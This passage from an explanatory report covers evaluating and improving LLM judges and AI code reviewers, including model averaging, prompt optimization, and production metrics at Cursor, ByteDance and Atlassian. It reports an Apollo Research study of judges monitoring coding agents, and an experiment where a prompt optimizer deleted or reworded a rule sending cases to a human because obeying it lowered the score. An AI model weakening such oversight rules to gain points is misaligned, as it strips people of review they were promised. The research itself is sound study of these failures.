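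Lail and Markham also tested calibration context, a past example with its score that shows the judge how to use the scale. GPT-5.4 gained 1 to 2 points with one run, but nothing with eight. An example from another type of question worked as well as one from the same type, so the examples probably helped by clarifying the scale rather than the task. For the mini model, adding an example to the criteria lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 79.2%, the same as without criteria.

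They also tried running the full model extra times only on answers where the mini model's scores varied, but this variation was a poor predictor of the mini model's mistakes. The method reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while running the mini model eight times reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

### Averaging different models

Different models have different biases, so combining them can remove errors that rerunning one model can't. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this with 16 models and 2,904 records of coding sessions. Apollo Research had a model insert faults into real sessions, such as exposed passwords or deletions the user hadn't authorised. Each judge model then rated the severity of the fault from 1 to 10.

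Averaging two different models almost always worked better than running one model twice. In one case, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, but the token was a type that any visitor to the site can see. The reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 3, and GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8, based on the worst possible consequences of a leak. Rerunning Nano would probably produce more high scores, while averaging its score with Gemini's lowers the result. A rule that distinguishes public tokens from secret ones would address the cause of Nano's high score.

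Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between two Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which helps explain why all of the best combinations included models from different providers.

Combining models improved only slightly on the best single model. Opus 4.8 alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, while the best pair reached 0.91 and the best three 0.92. Apollo Research chose these combinations on the same data it used to score them. Cheap models had more room to improve, and an average of two often beat one run of an expensive model. The cheap pair that Apollo Research recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs $0.044 per session, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8.

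Letting models reason before answering also helped the small ones, raising their Spearman correlation by 0.06 to 0.09, but made almost no difference to the strongest. A team whose small reviewer doesn't yet reason should test reasoning before paying for grading.

Apollo Research measured correlation and average error, and left precision for later work. Average error includes any constant bias in the scores, which a team could remove by moving the threshold. Correlation better measures what averaging adds, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it.

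The reference scores also depend on language models. Several models, told what fault had been inserted, scored and reviewed each session, and the researchers adjusted this pipeline until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases that they checked by hand. That agreement is reassuring, but part of the advantage of averaging over a single judge may come from its resemblance to the pipeline, which also used several models.

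### Rewriting a prompt without the reviewer's real mistakes

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic rewriting at the research organisation RAND. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and some smaller ones, graded school essays, answers about biology, attempts to get chatbots to do something harmful, and records of agents ordering DNA. People, mostly subject experts, had already graded all of this material.

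The simplest method was a single prompt with the graders' own instructions and a description of each score. Another was a generic rewrite, in which a model made those instructions more detailed after seeing some of the questions. A third used DSPy, a software library that searches for a prompt with low error on a set of examples. Real graded examples were scarce, so GPT-4.1 wrote artificial ones, another model checked their scores, and an expert looked over the results.

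The table gives the average distance from the human grade as a share of the scale, averaged over the five models.

| Material | Graders' instructions | Generic rewrite | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| Harmful requests | 0.119 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology answers | 0.168 | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| DNA orders | 0.058 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

DSPy did worse than the original instructions in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and material. Dev and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the artificial examples. The equivalent for a code reviewer would be learning from faults that no programmer would make.

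After optimization, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA orders (0.188), although their errors had differed before. This suggests a simpler failure, in which the new prompts led the models to give the same grades whatever the agent had done. Whatever the cause, a few dozen real graded cases would have exposed the problem before anyone used the prompts.

The study is a reason not to optimize on invented errors. Dev and colleagues never gave the optimizer a reviewer's real mistakes, so their results aren't evidence against rules drawn from those. They measured only the size of the errors, so the results don't show how rewriting affects precision. Their models are also several generations old.

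The biology answers came with checklists of up to 22 points. Checking the points one at a time, in separate calls, cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. The two larger models did slightly better with the whole list at once. A small reviewer that ignores some rules in a long list may therefore need more calls rather than better wording. But with only 48 answers, the differences for models other than Haiku could be due to chance.

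### When a useful rule costs points

An optimizer may also remove a good rule because following it earns no credit under the labels. Acharya and colleagues tested this on their sentiment task by adding a policy that the model must not classify any text mentioning "film" or "movie" and must send it to a human instead. The policy applied to 26% of cases. The score used for optimization rewarded only correct sentiment labels, so the model lost a point each time it obeyed the policy.

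Before optimization, the model obeyed the policy in 96.5% of the cases where it applied. When the optimizer could edit the policy, that rate fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Compared with a version with the policy locked, the edited prompts scored about 10 points higher on the measure used for optimization, but about 17 points lower on a measure that gave credit for sending the right cases to a human.

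Telling the optimizer not to edit the policy stopped it from deleting the text, but it still reworded the policy in 72.8% of candidate prompts. Locking the text in software worked better, but compliance with the policy still fell to 66.8%. The policy itself hadn't changed, so edits to other parts of the prompt had probably weakened its effect.

A code reviewer could have a rule that sends every change to the login system to a security engineer. If the labels record only whether the code was faulty, each sound change sent on under this rule will look like a false alarm, and the model editing the rules may weaken it. A team should lock such rules against edits and test separately whether the reviewer still follows them after each update.

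### Whether the editor and the reviewer need to be strong

Acharya and colleagues also varied the strength of the models, although they tested them on classification and science questions instead of reviews. Accuracy on the sentiment task was about 45% when the smallest models wrote the new prompts and about 55% when the largest did. Asking a small model for more drafts didn't make up the difference. This gives some support for having a strong model write the rules.

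How often a prompt edit helps also depends on the model that follows the prompt. One experiment on hard science questions kept the model that writes the edits fixed and measured how often a proposed edit raised the score early in the search. The score rose for 71% of edits when a frontier model followed the prompt, 50% for a large open-weight model and 21% for a small one. These percentages come from only two runs per model on small validation sets, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. A team with a weak reviewer can expect to reject many proposed edits, even sensible ones.

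Small judges can still gain a lot from rewritten criteria. Kleinkop and colleagues ran an experiment with shopping conversations, measuring average error against human labels rather than precision. The criteria that GPT-5.4 rewrote reduced GPT-5.4-nano's error over the whole stream by 28% compared with the original prompt. Rewriting reduced the compressed Gemma 4's error by 30% to 33%, depending on the settings.

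For one of the judges, Gemma, a simpler change reduced error more than GPT-5.4's criteria did. An algorithm searched for a good selection of human-scored examples to put in the prompt, which reduced Gemma's error by 39%. The same method reduced nano's error by only 8%, but the search for Gemma used a larger setting, which may account for some of the difference. Each figure is the median of only three runs.

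Combining methods helped only sometimes. For nano, rewriting the prompt with GEPA and then choosing examples cut the error by 33%, compared with 26% for GEPA alone. For Gemma, SIMBA, which adds both rules and examples based on past runs, cut the error most, by 44%. In a separate comparison of 23 settings on streams without a sudden change, a larger SIMBA setting used about 26 million tokens instead of 19 million and did no better. Only two of the 23 settings offered a good trade-off between error and tokens for both judges, and both worked by rewriting the criteria.

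## What production code review systems report

Shahidi and colleagues had a label for every code change in their tests. A company whose reviewer handles thousands of changes a day has no such labels, and paying people to check even a sample is an ongoing expense. Most companies therefore count how often developers act on the reviewer's comments. These counts cost almost nothing and are available within days, but they don't measure precision.

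### What companies count instead of correct flags

Production code review systems commonly report two measures. The *resolution rate* is the share of comments whose problem the author has dealt with before the change merges. Cursor has a language model judge this from the final code, while some researchers count a comment as resolved when somebody closes its discussion thread. The *outdated rate* is the share of comments where somebody later edited a flagged line. ByteDance and Atlassian both use it, though Atlassian calls it the "code resolution rate".

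Such a rate mixes correct and wrong comments, much as an imperfect grader's confirmations do. If precision is $\theta$, and developers change the code after a share $a$ of the correct comments and a share $c$ of the wrong ones, the company observes

$$\theta a + (1 - \theta)c$$

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this figure alone reveals little about the reviewer's precision, $\theta$. If developers act on 80% of correct comments ($a$) and 10% of incorrect ones ($c$), precision is 61%. If they act on only 60% of correct comments and $c$ is still 10%, precision is 85%. A team can find $a$ and $c$ only by having people label some comments as correct or incorrect.

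The same difficulty affects comparisons. The rate is 46% on code that OpenAI's agent Codex wrote by itself and 53% on code that people wrote. The reviewer may be less precise on Codex's code, or developers may care less about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to comments are positive, but that counts only people who reacted. They say that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which would be better evidence of the reviewer's value, but they give no figures.

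For comparison, developers later edit the flagged code after 35% to 46% of human reviewers' comments at ByteDance and about 45% at Atlassian. These rates are a poor measure of precision, because they would imply that most review comments by experienced engineers are wrong.

An edit to a flagged line may also have nothing to do with the comment. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject negative quantities but accepts them. A programmer reformats the commented line, the comment becomes outdated, and the function still accepts −3. Alenezi scripted 441 histories of this kind, using small Python programs with known faults, and checked every version with tests. An outdated-line measure counted the fault as resolved in 460 of the 631 versions where it was still present. The measure also missed some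 repairs because they added code around the flagged line without changing it.

That 72.9% error rate depends on how many cosmetic edits Alenezi put into the histories, so it doesn't estimate the rate in real projects. It also measures errors in judging whether faults were repaired, rather than the precision of the comments. Every comment in the histories was about a real fault, so counting a reformatted line as a success happens to classify the comment correctly. But if a comment were a false alarm, reformatting the line would make it count as a success too. A company could estimate how often this happens by counting edits to similar lines that the reviewer didn't flag. Neither ByteDance nor Atlassian reports such a baseline.

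Unresolved comments are not all false alarms either. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects, including 470 open threads in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment, often with a reply such as "Fixed", but nobody had closed the thread. Cursor's method should count those as resolved, since it checks the code. In 67 threads the comment was wrong, and in 12 it asked for something the code already did. Developers defended the code as intentional in 112 more, and disputed or dismissed the comment in 50. False alarms make up 17% to 51% of the threads, depending on how many of those last 162 are counted. However, developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, and the ones they ignored may be worse.

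Whether a developer acts on a comment also depends on the developer's experience and the comment's format. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that project newcomers addressed 16% of valid comments, while the most experienced contributors addressed 3.3%. Comments that were short or mostly code were addressed more often, perhaps because developers can paste the code in. A team that optimizes its reviewer for how often comments are addressed may therefore get comments that are easier to act on but no more accurate.

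### Cursor's Bugbot

Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% when Cursor released it in July 2025 to 78% in April 2026, when Cursor announced that Bugbot could learn rules from feedback. Zhao attributes the improvement up to that point "exclusively" to offline experiments, in which engineers changed Bugbot, tested the change and kept it if the rate went up.

*Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the first 40 of these experiments, which raised the resolution rate from 52% to over 70% by January 2026. The average number of bugs flagged per run also rose, from 0.4 to 0.7. Resolved bugs per run therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while unresolved bugs stayed at about 0.2.

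Cursor's largest gain came from redesigning its reviewer. Early versions made eight passes over each change, with the changed code in a different order each time, and dropped bugs that only one pass had found. In the autumn of 2025, Cursor replaced this fixed sequence with an agent that decides where to look and which tools to use. The old prompts had told the model to hold back because it raised too many false alarms. The new agent was too cautious, so the engineers rewrote the prompts to make it pursue every suspicious pattern. If an automated loop had been adding exceptions to the old prompts all summer, the new agent would have inherited instructions that made it even more cautious.

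Learned rules work differently from these experiments, because each project gets its own. Bugbot drafts candidate rules from three signals:

- reactions to its comments, such as a downvote;
- replies in which developers explain what was wrong with a comment;
- comments by human reviewers about problems that Bugbot missed.

Bugbot then evaluates each candidate rule against new code changes. A candidate with enough support becomes active and starts to influence reviews. Bugbot can disable an active rule that keeps receiving negative signals, and developers can also edit or delete rules. Zhao does not say how much support a rule needs or which model drafts it.

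Only the third signal can reveal an exception that is too broad, since nobody can downvote a comment that Bugbot no longer makes.

By the time of the announcement, users had turned on learning in more than 110,000 repositories, and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. If each rule belongs to one repository, at least about 60% of those repositories had no learned rule, which is another reason not to attribute the 78% to the rules.

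Later announcements don't isolate their effect. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* lists the 78% rate alongside several other changes that shipped in the same release. In June, Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) reported in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that Bugbot finds 10% more bugs per review, which they attributed to a new model and improvements in the software around it. Cursor's changelog entry of the same name gives the averages as 0.56 before and 0.62 after. Both are lower than January's 0.7 per run, but Bugbot may have become more selective, or Cursor may just have counted differently.

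Cursor could settle the question by switching learned rules off in a random selection of repositories. With 5,000 comments in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be under 2 percentage points, ignoring the similarity between comments from the same project. Bugbot was already reviewing more than two million changes a month in January. Cursor also has a benchmark of real code changes with human-labeled bugs. Scores on it would measure precision and recall directly, but Kaplan doesn't report any.

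The resolution rate depends on a language model's judgement. Kaplan says that Cursor checked examples with the programmers who wrote the code while developing the measure, and that the model was right about nearly all of them. The model can therefore probably identify whether an author fixed something. But a fix doesn't prove that the comment was right, and the author had read Bugbot's comment before deciding whether to make the fix, so the outcome isn't independent of the comment.

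Many teams similarly update their AI reviewer's instructions by hand. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 55% used instructions specific to a repository or team, and 25% added human feedback from reviews to the AI reviewer's instructions or context.

### ByteDance's BitsAI-CR

ByteDance published a true precision figure because it pays people to label comments. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that more than 12,000 of the company's staff use each week. The reviewer has 219 rules for five programming languages, covering problems that range from null values to spelling. The rules come from the company's existing code checkers and its engineers' past comments. Unlike the rules in the earlier sections, they enter the reviewer mainly through its training data.

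One model, RuleChecker, looks for violations, and a second, ReviewFilter, keeps or discards each comment. ByteDance fine-tuned the same model, Doubao-Pro, separately for each job, so the filter's advantage comes from its narrower task, not greater capability.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 1,397 code samples, 767 of which broke a rule.

| Training data | Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
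| Random human review comments | No | 16.8% | 31.6% |
| Random human review comments | Yes | 30.9% | 22.3% |
| Comments organised by the rules | No | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Comments organised by the rules | Yes | 65.6% | 39.8% |

The paper's headline improvement in precision, from 30.92% to 65.59%, compares the second row with the fourth. Both have the filter, so the gain comes from the training data. In the finished system, the filter raises precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowers recall by almost 6 points. It removed 147 of 612 comments, and 44 of those 147 (30%) were correct, so the filter would be worth having under the trade-off assumed earlier.

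There are reasons to discount these figures. Sun and colleagues drew the test samples from the same set of rules that organised the better training data, which favours the version trained on that data. They used the untrained Doubao-Pro to grade whether each comment matched the known fault, so models from one family wrote, filtered and graded the comments. They also report two other pairs of figures for the filter's effect, 54.5% to 67.1% and 60% to 75%, though all three pairs show an increase.

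The filter works best when it gives its verdict first and its reasons afterwards. In a separate test on 400 samples, filters trained this way reached 77% precision, compared with 63% when the training examples contained no reasons. In live use the filter can stop after the verdict, so the reasons improve its training without slowing it down. Filters that reasoned before the verdict kept more correct comments but took 31 seconds per sample instead of 1.7.

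After release, staff labelled up to a tenth of the comments each day, and the team used the errors to retrain the models. Over 18 weeks, the precision of the comments that developers saw rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%. Because people labelled live comments, this is the best evidence of improvement from any of the companies. But there was no comparison group, and the switch to the new rules and the filter happened during the early part of the rise.

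The outdated rate, which Sun and colleagues report only for Go, stayed at about 15% for the first ten weeks even though precision was improving. It reached about 20% after the team had expanded the list to 73 rules, and 26.7% by week 18. Even if every edit had followed a correct comment, developers would have acted on little more than a third of the correct comments when precision was at its peak.

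The last part of the rise began when the team started removing rules whose comments were correct but ignored. For example, a developer downvoted a comment objecting to a "magic number" (a value such as 100 written directly into the code), even though the comment agreed with the coding standards. The team assesses each rule over 14 days against targets of about 65% precision and a 25% outdated rate, and can then block a category of comment without retraining the model.

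Removing such rules gives developers fewer comments to read, but it also raises the average outdated rate without improving any remaining comment. Magic-number comments make up about a fifth of all comments and have an outdated rate of 18.9%, so dropping them alone would raise the average over all categories from about 23.5% to 24.7%.

The measure could also lead a team to remove the wrong rules. Developers edited the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling, but after only 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The SQL injection figure is probably based on a few dozen comments at most, and Sun and colleagues don't report removing that rule. But a script that applied the target mechanically would have removed it, so a team should exempt rules about serious faults from any test based on what developers choose to fix.

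### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian, which makes the code hosting service Bitbucket, filters its automated reviewer's comments instead of changing the reviewer's instructions. A small open-source language model called ModernBERT reads each comment and predicts how likely the code's author is to edit the flagged line. Comments that score below a threshold never reach the author. Atlassian trained the model on its reviewer's past comments, labelled by whether somebody had later edited the line.

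The first version learned from about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories. For about 40% of the comments it let through, developers then edited the line commented on. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its internal repositories, that share fell to about 33%, a case of drift. Retraining on about 53,000 comments, including those from the new repositories, brought it back to about 40%. Atlassian changed both the amount and the source of the training data, so we can't tell whether more comments from the old repositories alone would have helped.

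Changing the model caused less trouble. When Atlassian switched the model that writes the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, the rate stayed about the same, although the ranker was trained only on GPT-4o's comments. Lail and Markham, by contrast, found that one sentence of instructions helped one judge and harmed another. A filter on the output may be more likely than a rule in the prompt to keep working after a change of model, because it doesn't depend on how the new model interprets an instruction.

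The ranker takes only the comment as input, not the code. If the reviewer writes "this value may be null" about two functions and is right about only one, both comments get the same score. The ranker can learn that developers tend to ignore comments about naming, but it can't check whether a particular comment is true. Its training data also have verification bias, because the comments it suppresses get no labels.

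### Who supplies the signal and who publishes the figure

| System | What feedback changes | Source of the signal | Reported change | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugbot's offline experiments | Design, models and prompts | An LLM's reading of the merged code | Resolution rate from 52% to 78% | Cursor, the seller |
| Bugbot's learned rules | Instructions for one repository | Reactions, replies and human reviewers' comments | None that isolates the rules | Cursor, the seller |
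| BitsAI-CR | Training data and the list of active rules | Human labels, later edits, likes and dislikes | Precision from about 25% to 75%; outdated rate in Go from about 15% to 26.7% | ByteDance, the developer and user |
| Atlassian's ranker | Training data for a filter | Later edits to the flagged line | Outdated rate from about 33% back to about 40% | Atlassian, the seller |

None of these companies describes a stronger model that grades the reviewer's verdicts. The feedback comes from developers or from staff who label comments, and Cursor's LLM judge decides only whether an author fixed something. The figures are therefore evidence that feedback can improve a live reviewer. However, only the learned rules in Cursor's Bugbot and ByteDance's block list resemble a write-back, and neither company measured those changes against the kind of control a fair test needs.

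Zhao also compares Bugbot with its competitors on public repositories, using Cursor's own judge. Cynthia and colleagues, who work at universities, compare three of the same products by counting closed threads instead.

| Reviewer | Resolution rate according to Zhao | Resolution rate according to Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
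| OpenAI Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Copilot ranks well behind Bugbot in one study and slightly ahead of it in the other. The two studies used different projects and probably different versions of the products, and developers can close a thread without fixing anything, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong. Cynthia and colleagues also found that the products comment on different things. Functional defects made up 88% of Bugbot's resolved comments and 89% of Codex's, but only 18% of Copilot's. Another 20% of Copilot's were about documentation. Documentation fixes are quick and rarely disputed, so a reviewer that reports more of them can have a higher resolution rate without being right more often about bugs.
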